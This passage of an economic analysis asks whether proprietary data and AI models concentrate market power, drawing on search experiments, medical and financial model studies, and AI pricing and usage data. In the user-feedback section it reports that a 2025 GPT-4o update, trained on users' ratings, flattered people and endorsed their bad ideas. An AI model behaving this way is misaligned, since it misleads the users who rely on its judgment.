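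People without the leader's suggestions clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often than the others and pressed the ordinary search button 5.7% more often. They searched about as much as before. As in the Bing experiment, a modest drop in quality didn't drive people away.

The loss also shrank, from between 8% and 9% in the first three weeks to about 4% in the last few. Lei and colleagues think the company's own suggestions improved because people clicked on them more once the leader's were gone, which gave the company more data to learn from. In a smaller sample of detailed logs, the loss was about 85% smaller for queries that the same person had entered before, and it was also smaller for queries that many other people had entered. This evidence is less direct than the main result, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which queries built up a history. But they checked several other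 explanations, such as users getting used to worse suggestions, and the data didn't support them.

If Lei and colleagues are right, a company that relies on the leader gets a better product now but learns more slowly. Moving the leader's suggestions further down the list may be a compromise. In a one-day test with about 250,000 other users, this cut clicks by 3.6%, compared with 6.4% for removing them, and still let the company learn more from its own suggestions.

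The company received finished suggestions, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the leader's data and algorithm. The loss was also concentrated in popular categories, which seems to contradict the Cliqz results, but a popular category can contain many rare queries. Suggestions also have to be current, and an engine with a huge number of users detects sudden surges in searches first.

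### Longer histories

Data can grow in more than one direction. A shop can sell more kinds of product, or it can sell the same products for longer. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, compared the two with Amazon's sales forecasts. In theory, the errors should shrink in proportion to

1/√N + 1/√T

where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods for which a product has been on sale. Going from 4 periods to 16 halves the second term, but going from 100 to 112 reduces it by only about 5%. In Amazon's data, forecasts did improve as products built up longer histories. Adding more products made almost no difference.

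The result is evidence against the idea that size alone wins. It suggests that a shop with a tenth of Amazon's range could forecast sales of its own products about as well as Amazon does, once it had sold them for as long. It would still have to wait for those sales histories to build up or buy them. The study covers only one company and one task, and forecasting next month's sales has little in common with producing search results, so broader data may help elsewhere.

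In search, longer user histories seem to make everyone's clicks more useful. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, studied Yahoo search logs and found that each additional search improved the results more when Yahoo had longer histories of the people searching. A click by one person is a better guide to what another wants if the two have chosen similar pages in the past.

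A draft of the study, *Data Network Effects* (2019), describes about 80 million searches by 29 million users in the summer of 2010. Schäfer and Sapi compared queries that began the month with a 25% click-through rate and received 10,000 searches. The rate rose by about 8 percentage points when the searchers had long histories and by 4.8 points when they had short ones. Searchers with long histories averaged nearly five recorded searches each, compared with fewer than three for those with short histories. These counts are low because the logs were only a sample of Yahoo's traffic.

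This comparison uses existing queries, not an experiment. Frequent users may search for different things or choose their words better, and Yahoo might have improved its results for those queries anyway. The logs also identify browsers, so two people sharing a computer count as one. Still, the result suggests that the 24.8% estimate for Bing may be incomplete, because Allcott and colleagues measured the benefit of more searches for a query, but not the effect of having more data on each searcher. In *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (2020), an intermediate version of their paper, Schäfer and Sapi conclude that an engine with longer user histories may improve faster than an equally efficient rival with just as many users.

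In Hagiu and Wright's terms, this combines learning across users with learning within one user, and the combination can protect a leader almost as a telephone network does. It also complicates data sharing, because privacy rules may require a company to remove personal histories before it shares its click data, and those histories may be part of what made the data valuable.

### From search engines to AI models

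The diminishing returns and the importance of rare cases probably both carry over to AI models that learn from their users. Suppose each of 500 hospitals sees a certain disease twice a year. An assistant learning from one hospital's doctors would have two chances a year to be corrected on that disease, while a vendor that pooled data from all 500 would have 1,000. For routine check-ups, a single hospital might already supply all the corrections the assistant can use, so the pooled data would look nearly worthless when averaged over all patients. But mistakes on the rare disease may do far more harm than a bad search result, which wastes a few seconds of the user's time, so an average that weights every case equally is a poor guide to what a hospital should pay for.

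A general AI model can also answer questions that nobody has asked it before, because it has learned from a vast amount of text. The older search engines in these studies relied much more on clicks from earlier searches. All the measurements of extra data's value use records from before February 2023, when Microsoft built a version of ChatGPT into Bing. Klein and colleagues mention that change as a possible example of a rival competing with a better algorithm. If a model can handle a rare disease from textbooks and journals, the vendor's 1,000 corrections lose much of their value.

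Clicks are also unusually good training material because they cost nothing, arrive within seconds and usually show whether the user found what they wanted. A doctor, by contrast, may accept an AI summary without noticing an error in it. Staff at Stanford had to compare summaries with patients' files to find out how often the summaries were wrong, which they could not have learned from a log of accepted summaries. A vendor therefore probably learns less from each use of a medical assistant than Google does from each search.

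Hospitals should respond more strongly to quality than the people in the Bing experiment did. Stanford tests models on its own questions and can send its work to a different vendor, so it would have a fair chance of noticing a better product. A data lead would therefore be worth more in hospitals than in search. But defaults may matter about as much in hospitals as they do in search, because doctors are likely to use the assistant that opens inside their record software, much as most people use the search engine that came with their browser.

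The Chinese experiment most closely resembles the situation of a company that rents a frontier model. Such a company gets a better product immediately but may be slower to build one of its own. The rental terms may also limit what it can learn from the model. Lei and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2024 terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop a competing product.

These studies measure only how a system improves from past cases, so they don't put a value on input data such as this morning's potassium reading. The Yahoo results do suggest that patients' records could also help train AI models. If a model learns more from a correction that comes with the patient's history, a vendor with both would improve its model faster than one with only the corrections, and it would need the hospitals' permission to get the histories.

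## What does proprietary domain data add to a strong general model?

Language models learn from four main kinds of data. Nearly every maker trains on public text, most collect feedback from users, and some pay experts to write tasks and answers. The fourth kind is records that firms keep private, such as a hospital's patient files, which model makers mostly don't have. The view that proprietary data will concentrate control over advanced AI depends on these records adding something that a general model can't get from the other three kinds.

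### Public text

Models learn language, facts and a good deal of reasoning from public text, but rival makers can all use it, so it gives none of them a lasting lead. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe open collections as a floor for the commercial data market, because nobody will pay much for data that is no more useful than a free collection. They also estimate that foundation models use less than 0.01% of the world's data. However, they work for a data company, and the volume of data is a poor guide to its value, since a year of car park footage is a lot of data but contains almost no knowledge.

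In 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch on 363 billion tokens of news, company filings and earnings transcripts, along with general text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released the month Bloomberg announced its model, soon did better on most financial tasks without any special focus on finance. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of investment reasoning, finds the same pattern across financial language models. Specialised training helps a lot with simple tasks, such as deciding whether a headline is good news for a company, but it doesn't close the gap on complex reasoning.

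BloombergGPT's loss to GPT-4 is limited evidence about the value of private data. Company filings are public, so GPT-4 could have learned from many of the same documents, and the two models differed in much more than their data.

### Feedback from users

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, predicts a programmer's next edit and lets the programmer accept it by pressing a key. In September 2025 the company reported that it was training its prediction model on these reactions. In its simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for making a suggestion is

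0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to stay quiet unless the chance is above 25%. Cursor said that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. A model maker with no code editor of its own would have had no such reactions to learn from.

OpenAI's experience a few months earlier was much worse. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In May the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped weaken the signal that limited flattery. Users in a small trial had also liked the update.

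In Hagiu and Wright's model, a product never gets worse as it learns from more customers, but GPT-4o got worse as it learned from more users' ratings. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't have fixed it, because they measured whether people liked an answer, and OpenAI also needed to know whether the answer was good. Data on which code suggestions programmers accept has the same weakness in principle. But a programmer usually finds out quickly when accepted code doesn't work, whereas someone who gets bad advice about a business plan may not find out for a year.

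### How records get into a system

A hospital can use its records to train a model from scratch, to fine-tune an existing model, or for retrieval, which means looking up the relevant documents when someone asks a question.

Training from scratch keeps the records away from every outside model maker, but it costs the most, and the hospital may not be able to share the resulting model. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) cites researchers who trained models with billions of parameters on notes from the University of Florida's health system and never released them, probably because the models might have repeated patients' private details.

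Fine-tuning can take two forms. The hospital can continue pre-training the model on its notes, so that the model learns their abbreviations and odd layout. Or it can supply examples with the right answers attached, such as a discharge note labeled with whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. If the model is closed, the hospital has to upload those examples to the company that hosts it. A contract can forbid the company to train its other models on them, though the hospital would struggle to check whether the company complied.

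With retrieval, the records are input data, as in the Stanford and Brussels assistants. The host processes only a few passages at a time, but after a year of heavy use it could have processed a large part of the archive.

| Route | What changes in the model | What a closed model's host receives | If the hospital changes models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Everything | Nothing | It has to train again |
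| Fine-tuning | Some or all parameters | The training examples | It has to fine-tune again |
| Retrieval | Nothing | Passages attached to each question | It can reuse the records at once |

If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own server, as the Brussels hospital does, the model maker receives nothing by any of these routes.

### Specialised models against general ones

In finance, general models have mostly outperformed specialized ones. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) asked models to find errors in financial documents and scored them on F1, a measure that falls when a model misses errors or flags correct text. Dianjin-R1-7B, a small open-weight model fine-tuned for finance, scored 15.81% overall. It did better than the general model it was built on, but GPT-4o scored 52% on errors of general knowledge and 38% on errors of financial reasoning. The study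 concludes that the base model's ability largely determines how much fine-tuning can achieve.

*RealFin* (2026) compared five general models with five financial models on professional exam questions. On one version of the corporate finance questions, the general models scored between 82% and 91%, and the financial models between 0% and 60%. On another version, three financial models reached 90%, about the same as most of the general models. The financial models also did relatively better on questions the researchers had revised, where general models tended to guess instead of noticing that information was missing.

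Developers of financial models have published contrary evidence. *FEVO* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both much larger, on most of its financial tests. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) reports a similar advantage over general reasoning models such as Alibaba's Qwen3. However, developers choose which rivals to test against, and GPT-4o was more than a year old when *FEVO* came out. Both projects also started from a general model, so they are better evidence for adding specialised training to a strong model than for replacing one.

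Something similar has happened in law. In 2024 Harvey, which makes an assistant for law firms, worked with OpenAI to train a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of American case law, and lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. By May 2025, Harvey reported that seven general models had outscored its original system on its own test of legal work. Court opinions are mostly public, so other companies could build the same collection.

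Medicine has the most evidence. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on medical cases and found that general models consistently beat specialised ones, though the specialised models did well for their size. In *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 averaged about 72% on one set of questions, compared with 61% for the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B. These comparisons don't separate the effect of medical training from the effect of starting with a better model. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) addresses this by comparing medical models with the general models they were built from, using questions about scientific articles. It found a significant difference in only one pair.

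Doctors, however, use products such as OpenEvidence, an assistant that answers clinical questions from the medical literature, rather than bare models. Two studies contradict each other on how such products compare with general models. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) puts general models well ahead. In the version published in *Nature Medicine*, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing-exam questions and OpenEvidence 89.6%. On realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. One reviewer wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) that the study's design had "fundamental flaws".

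Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. In their study, 149 practising doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each answer. The main score was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 scored −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

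Parts of the comparison favored OpenEvidence. The 620 questions came from its own users, and the company sent out the surveys. About half of the doctors had OpenEvidence accounts, and its lead was smaller among those who didn't. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. But OpenEvidence also led, by a smaller margin, on questions from a public test that OpenAI had created.

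Neither study shows that proprietary records matter. Feng and colleagues credit engineering and customisation for the result, and other companies can buy access to OpenEvidence's main source, the medical literature. Exam scores are also becoming useless for telling these products apart. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company's new Darwin model answered every question correctly on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. The journalist Simon Spichak points to a bigger gap, the shortage of evidence on whether any of these tools improve patients' health.

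### Records that general models have never seen

Exam questions test textbook knowledge. A hospital also needs information that isn't in any textbook, such as which of its current patients will return within a month.

For *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a family of small models, Lang1, on 80 billion tokens of clinical notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and 627 billion tokens from the internet. Four of the researchers had also worked on the Vishwanath study, so largely the same group found general models ahead on medical knowledge and behind on hospital operations.

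The Lang1 study tested models on five predictions, including readmission, death within 30 days and whether an insurer would refuse a claim. It measured performance with AUROC, which for readmission is the chance that the model rates a random patient who came back as riskier than a random patient who didn't. Guessing gives 50%. Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models did badly on four of the five tasks, scoring between 36.6% and 71.7%. After fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter version of Lang1 beat general models that had no fine-tuning and were up to 671 times its size, by as much as 23.66%. Its lead over fine-tuned general models was only 3.64% to 6.75%.

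Most of the value therefore seems to come from the examples with known outcomes, which can also improve a general model if its maker or the hospital has access to them. The specialised model adds a smaller benefit. Lang1 also worked well on data from another health system, which suggests that a hospital's archive may be replaceable.

Epic, the record-software company, has far more records. Its Cosmos database pools records from 310 health systems, with patients' names and other identifying details removed. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes three models, called Comet, trained on the histories of 118 million of these patients. Most of the researchers work for Epic or Microsoft.

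Comet learns from sequences of medical events instead of sentences, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. It learns to predict the next event and how much time will pass before it. To estimate a patient's risk, it generates many possible futures from their history. If the patient returns to hospital in 9 out of 60 of those futures, the estimated risk is 15%.

The researchers compared Comet with models trained separately for each of 78 tasks. The largest Comet model matched or beat them on most tasks. For readmission within 30 days, it had an AUROC of 77.0%, compared with 71.7% for the best single-purpose model. It did worse than the single-purpose models at predicting heart disease and strokes in patients with high cholesterol, and the researchers don't know why. They didn't test any general language models, so the results show how much one model can learn from pooled records,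 but not how it would compare with GPT or Claude.

Comet kept improving as the researchers increased its size and training. They estimated the best number of parameters N and training tokens D for a given amount of computing C:

N = A × C^0.520

D = B × C^0.512

A and B are constants. With ten times the computing power, the model and the amount of training should each be about 3.3 times larger. Language models trained on text follow almost the same rule, but Comet needs about 1,000 tokens of medical events per parameter, so data becomes a constraint much sooner. The largest Comet model has only one billion parameters, compared with 235 billion in the Brussels hospital's model, yet it trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. The training set has roughly 136 billion tokens, so the model must have gone through it about 12 times. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, a model ten times larger would need more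 than 70 passes, and rereading the same patients would probably stop helping well before then.

So the scarce input for Comet is patient records. Many organisations could afford to train a one-billion-parameter model, but very few could assemble 118 million medical histories. Epic, which did, is a medical-records software company rather than a hospital or a frontier lab. It offers what it builds from Cosmos only to health systems that contribute their data, so a hospital that left would lose the predictions, while the loss of its records would have little effect on Cosmos. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* reports that 20 organisations are testing the model, now called Curiosity.

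Hospitals aren't ready to rely on such models yet. Stanford HAI's *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky* places the models at about the stage of language models in 2019 and 2020, between GPT-2 and GPT-3. It warns that doctors who treat a simulated future as a reliable forecast could overtreat some patients and miss others who are in danger.

### Buying or inventing the missing data

A model maker that can't get a hospital's records can instead hire doctors to write difficult practice cases for the model, along with good answers and grading criteria. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that Mercor, a company that connects AI labs with experts for this kind of work, has reached annual revenue of $450 million. Buyers typically pay for the experts' hours plus a fee.

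This works when the expert knows the answer. A good lawyer can explain what is wrong with a contract, and a thousand lawyers can cover most of the mistakes people make in contracts. Expert data could therefore replace much of what a law firm's archive would teach a model. But a cardiologist can't recall which 3% of several thousand patients had a stroke within three years, or what their blood tests had in common, so that information has to come from records.

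Synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data, is cheaper still. Abbott and Marar expect it to ease shortages, and cite an MIT image model that was trained on synthetic pictures and outperformed models trained on real ones. They accept that synthetic data inherits the gaps and biases of the sample it is generated from and can't fully replace real data. Models that rely on it too heavily can deteriorate, a problem known as model collapse. In the research they cite, rare cases disappear first, and in medicine those are often the cases hospitals most need help with.

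Synthetic data is much safer when something outside the model can check it. A model can write programming exercises, and a computer can run each solution and discard the ones that fail. A model can also invent patient records, but no test can show whether an invented patient would really have had a stroke. The invented outcomes therefore add no information beyond what was already in the model or the data behind it.

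### When better data becomes a bottleneck

The value of special data may depend on how capable a model its buyer wants to build. He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, argue that good data is cheap for makers of weak models and a bottleneck for makers of frontier ones. In their theory, capability z is the share of tasks a model can solve, and the computing needed to reach it is

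C = (1 − z)^(−1/b) − 1

where b is the quality of the data. The maker pays 1 for each unit of computing and an extra p for the data that goes with it. It will buy better data as long as the total cost is no higher than with ordinary data.

If free public text has a quality of 0.5 and a special collection has a quality of 1, the maker would pay at most 1/(1 − z).

| Share of tasks solved | Computing with free data | Computing with special data | Highest price per unit of computing |
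|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 99 | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9,999 | 99 | 100 |

A developer satisfied with solving half of all tasks would pay up to 2 per unit. One aiming for 99% would pay up to 100, because reaching 99% with free data would take 101 times as much computing.

This result arises because the theory puts data quality, b, in the exponent, so better data saves a larger share of the computing as the target rises. If better data cut the computing to a third at every level, the highest price would be 2 for every maker, including those at the frontier. He and colleagues take the general shape of their curve from research on how language models improve with scale, but the role of b is their own assumption.

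They also assume that a maker uses a single source of data for all of training. Real makers combine public text with many smaller collections, so one data holder's refusal usually has only a small effect on them. The theory also treats capability as a single number, but records of hospital readmissions might make a model much better at predicting readmissions without helping it write software. Domain data can be a bottleneck in its own domain without holding back the frontier in general. The experience of finance and law fits this better than the idea that every frontier maker must buy such data at almost any price.

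Abbott and Marar argue that data is no barrier to entry. They rely mostly on examples of companies that built general models, often from public text, and their argument is a good one for those companies. Part of it is that the right kind of data matters more than the amount. For example, they expect a face-recognition system for a large American city to learn more from 100,000 varied faces than from a million faces of one race or gender. This helps newcomers if they can buy the right data, but if that data is a few million patient histories with known outcomes, the same reasoning implies that the holders of those histories are more important.

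### Data that stays scarce

Private data is worth more to a model when it records facts that nobody could guess. A general model could write most of a hospital's confidential manual for new staff without seeing it, but it couldn't guess the terms a firm has agreed with each supplier. The firm can usually supply those terms by retrieval, though, and use them with any model.

Data in forms other than ordinary text is harder to replace, because little of it appears in the internet text used to train models. Comet's sequences of medical events are one example, and a factory's vibration readings in the months before each breakdown would be another. But a rival with similar machines could collect its own readings.

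Some data stays scarce because it keeps changing. A patient's morning potassium reading is out of date by evening, so nobody can buy these readings in advance. But they give a hospital no advantage over other hospitals, which all have their own.

Records of outcomes are probably the hardest domain data to replace. An expert can't write them from memory, a model can't safely invent them, and a newcomer who needs three-year treatment outcomes has to wait three years or get the records from someone who has them. Lang1's success in a second health system suggests that many hospitals could supply roughly equivalent records, so a single hospital has little bargaining power. A pool on the scale of Cosmos has few substitutes, and whoever runs it is in a much stronger bargaining position than the hospitals that contributed the records.

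## Are AI models becoming interchangeable?

The view that proprietary data will concentrate control over advanced AI assumes that AI models are becoming interchangeable, like wheat of a given grade. A mill that buys such wheat can quickly switch farms, and it pays little more than the wheat cost to grow.

AI models would be commodities if buyers could replace one maker's model with another's and get results about as good, and if switching were quick and cheap. Competition would also have to keep prices close to the cost of running the model for one more customer, with makers losing business if they charged much more. Models could meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a hospital that had adapted its software to one model could find it hard to switch to another that was equally good.

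### Records from two marketplaces

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. It uses prices and token counts from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection and that handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. It also uses records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that show which models each business customer used between July 2023 and June 2025. It compares models' abilities using the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. A later version with the same title, written by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, uses only the OpenRouter data.

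Neither marketplace represents the whole market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and nearly half of their recent use was programming. They had also chosen a service whose main attraction is easy switching. Azure's customers are probably more typical businesses, but OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time. Fradkin also works for Amazon, and Tadelis and Peng work for Microsoft. Both companies sell access to models.

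Even so, records of what customers did are better evidence than most earlier figures, which came largely from surveys. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo Ventures ran some of those surveys. Both have invested in AI companies and benefit when the market looks large and fast-growing.

### A thousandfold fall in price

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model at each level of the Intelligence Index and found that the price of matching GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the fall at only about 60-fold over 45 months. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, and its price chart is based partly on Andreessen Horowitz's figures. Mozilla blends the prices of input and output tokens, while Demirer and colleagues use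 input prices alone. The two estimates may also use different sets of models as equivalents to GPT-4.

Even the smaller figure is a very fast decline. By comparison, deregulation cut the price of a long-distance phone call by about 90% over 15 years, according to passages of the 2026 article reproduced in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. The same passages give three reasons for the fall in AI prices: better designs and training methods produce the same capability from smaller models, the hardware and software that run models have become more efficient, and sellers compete.

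Falling prices are a sign of commoditisation mainly when competition causes them, since even a monopolist whose costs fell a thousandfold would probably cut its prices, though by less. The better test is how far prices exceed the cost of serving the models. Makers of closed models rarely publish that cost, but the pricing of open-weight models offers a useful comparison.

Any company with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. In late 2025, 14 such models each had at least ten hosts on OpenRouter. Most closed models had a single seller, and where several companies sold the same one, their prices were almost identical. Weighted by use, 10.5% of open-weight prices changed in a typical week, compared with 0.9% of closed-model prices. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

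Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models while holding their index scores constant. Open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed ones, with estimates from 85% to 91% depending on which other features were held constant. If a closed model costs $3 per million tokens, an open-weight model with the same score would cost about 40 cents. Some of the difference may reflect higher running costs, or qualities that the index misses. But if the models were interchangeable, buyers would have no reason to pay seven times as much for closed ones, and closed models had most of the business.

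Even hosts of the same open-weight model aren't perfectly interchangeable. Their prices differ widely, partly because faster hosts charge more. When a host cut its price by 10%, the number of tokens it processed rose by about 12%, whereas in a commodity market it would have taken nearly all of its rivals' customers. This estimate comes from day-to-day price changes, so it misses customers who take months to react. It also partly reflects OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts.

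### Why buyers still pay for the best

In 2025, customers mostly bought better models, although GPT-4's level of capability had become so cheap that they could have cut their bills almost to nothing. The average price on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and ranged from $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Over the same period, the score of the model behind the median token rose from 30 to 44 on the index's 100-point scale.

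IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper* describes the same pattern over a longer period. In late 2021, OpenAI charged $60 to process a million tokens with GPT-3. Three years later, models that matched GPT-3 cost six cents per million tokens, but the most capable models were still expensive.

Suppose a company uses 100 million tokens a month. Ordinary tasks, such as sorting emails, take up 80 million, and any model as good as this year's best will always be able to do them. The other 20 million go to hard tasks, for which the company always wants the best model available. Each year's best model costs $10 per million tokens, and the price of that level of capability then falls tenfold a year, as it did for GPT-3.

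| Year | Price of the first year's capability | Price of the best model | Monthly bill for ordinary tasks | Monthly bill for hard tasks | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $10 | $800 | $200 | $10.00 |
| 1 | $1 | $10 | $80 | $200 | $2.80 |
| 2 | $0.10 | $10 | $8 | $200 | $2.08 |
| 3 | $0.01 | $10 | $0.80 | $200 | $2.01 |

After three years, the ordinary tasks cost less than a dollar a month, and more than 99% of the company's spending goes to the maker of the best model. If the company had used the best model for everything, its average price would still be $10, and someone looking only at the average would conclude that AI hadn't become cheaper.

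The average price can also fall while the best model's price stays the same. If the company finds a hundred times as many ordinary tasks by year 3, it uses 8,000 million cheap tokens for $80, and its average price drops to about 3.5 cents per million tokens. The best model then accounts for 0.25% of the tokens and 71% of the spending.

OpenRouter moved in this direction in 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, paid token use rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, so the average price fell by 83%. In the last four weeks, customers used 39% more tokens than in the previous four but spent about the same amount. The finding that average prices hold steady was therefore true of 2025 but no longer describes this marketplace.

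In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first increase in the list price of an open model. Customers had some protection because other hosts could offer the same model for less if DeepSeek's new price was well above the cost of serving it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models sold at a discount of almost 90% in 2025 but attracted surprisingly little business. Demirer and colleagues describe these models' share of OpenRouter's tokens as consistently below 30%, but their own monthly figures show it rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August. It fell back to 25% by December, after xAI released a cheap closed model for programmers, Grok Code Fast 1. Buyers may have noticed weaknesses that the index didn't measure, or worried about privacy and customer support.

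A year later, open-weight models process most of the tokens on some marketplaces. One is a service much like OpenRouter's, run by Vercel, which hosts websites and apps. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the service's tokens in August 2026, and that the average price per token fell by 23.2%. By October their share was above 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

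*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that tokens from open-weight models accounted for only 14% of estimated spending in August. The average token from a closed model therefore cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model. Part of that gap exists because customers give closed models harder work, so it doesn't mean that they paid eight times as much for the same thing.

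Figures from marketplaces can also mislead because so much use happens elsewhere. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all available measurements of open models' adoption "incredibly imprecise". Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, announced that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models alone. This is more than 280 trillion a week, compared with OpenRouter's total of 210 trillion in a week of November 2026. Fireworks has an incentive to publicise a large number, but if the figure is roughly right, OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market.

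Capability is easier to compare. Mozilla estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about 4.4 months, and it cites an estimate of four months from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's figure uses data from METR, a group that tests how long a task an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For closed models that length has doubled about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed model can handle tasks

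2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

times as long as the best open model can. When closed models manage 12-hour tasks, open ones manage tasks of about 7 hours. Mozilla also estimates that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models, which would let them catch up if it continued. But trends like this rest on a small number of models, and Mozilla would like open models to win.

### Changing leaders and loyal customers

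If customers can switch easily, the leading model should lose its position quickly when a better one appears. This happened on OpenRouter, where the ten most popular models of December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use and none of them had existed in February. The leading developer also changed. Anthropic had about half of all tokens early in the year, Google had just over 40% by midyear, and xAI overtook both after it released Grok Code Fast 1.

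The turnover continued in 2026. In late November 2025, one Chinese model was among OpenRouter's nine most popular. A year later there were six, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and a DeepSeek model led with 65 trillion tokens a week. The change is less dramatic when measured by requests instead of tokens. Mozilla reports that Google had led in requests for 51 weeks when DeepSeek passed it in August 2026.

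Customers' rush to new models suggests that they can switch easily, but also that they see real differences between models, which is evidence against interchangeability. If all models were equally good, customers would have little reason to rush to a new one.

Demirer and colleagues tracked use in the 20 days before and after a model's release to see where its customers came from. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost hardly any use. The release of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not a frontier model, seemed to attract new use without taking much from any rival. Other events in the same weeks could have affected these results. Still, Anthropic's customers seem to have treated its old and new models as much closer substitutes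 for each other than for other companies' models, even on a marketplace where switching companies takes very little work.

In the Azure records, the share of companies using more than one model in a month doubled from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of these companies put over 90% of their use into one model, which suggests that they were trying out the others rather than dividing their work among them. And since almost all the popular models on Azure were OpenAI's, a company that used two of them may still have depended on one developer.

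Other counts of multi-homing have similar problems. In a survey for Mozilla's report, half of developers used both open and closed models, but the survey doesn't show how they divided their work between them. Databricks, which sells data software, publishes an index of how many model providers its customers use. The index counts every provider a customer has used since 20 July 2026, so a company that tried Gemini once in late July and has used Claude ever since would count as using two.

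But a customer can have bargaining power without dividing its work among several models. A hospital could send every question to one model and still get good terms if the model's maker knew the hospital could leave within a week. Stanford's hospital, with its router and test questions, is in roughly that position. A hospital without them might use the same model just as much and find it very hard to leave. The two hospitals would look the same in usage records, so those records are weak evidence of how hard switching is for customers who have never tried it.

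### How followers catch up

A lag of four months is short, considering how much the leaders spend. This is partly because researchers publish their methods and change jobs, and once a company has shown that something works, its rivals know what to aim for. Makers of open-weight models share even more, since a newcomer can download a finished model and train it further without paying for pre-training. The cost of reaching any given capability has also been falling, by half every eight months according to an estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite.

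Followers can also learn directly from the leader's model through distillation. A follower sends the leader's model a very large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It pays only for the tokens, not for the experts, failed experiments and computing that made those answers good. Distillation can also produce a smaller model that imitates a larger one and costs less to run.

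Distillation works much better for catching up than for overtaking, because the follower learns to do what the leader's model already does. It also requires access to that model. A ban on such copying, like the one in OpenAI's terms, has little effect unless the company can detect who is breaking it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have apparently become better at preventing distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that safeguards against distillation have helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model of the Chinese company Z.AI. Z.AI had planned to release it in November 2026. If the sources are right, the followers moved quickly partly because the leaders were willing to sell them access to their models, and the leaders can partly restrict that access.

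### Fewer chips for the followers

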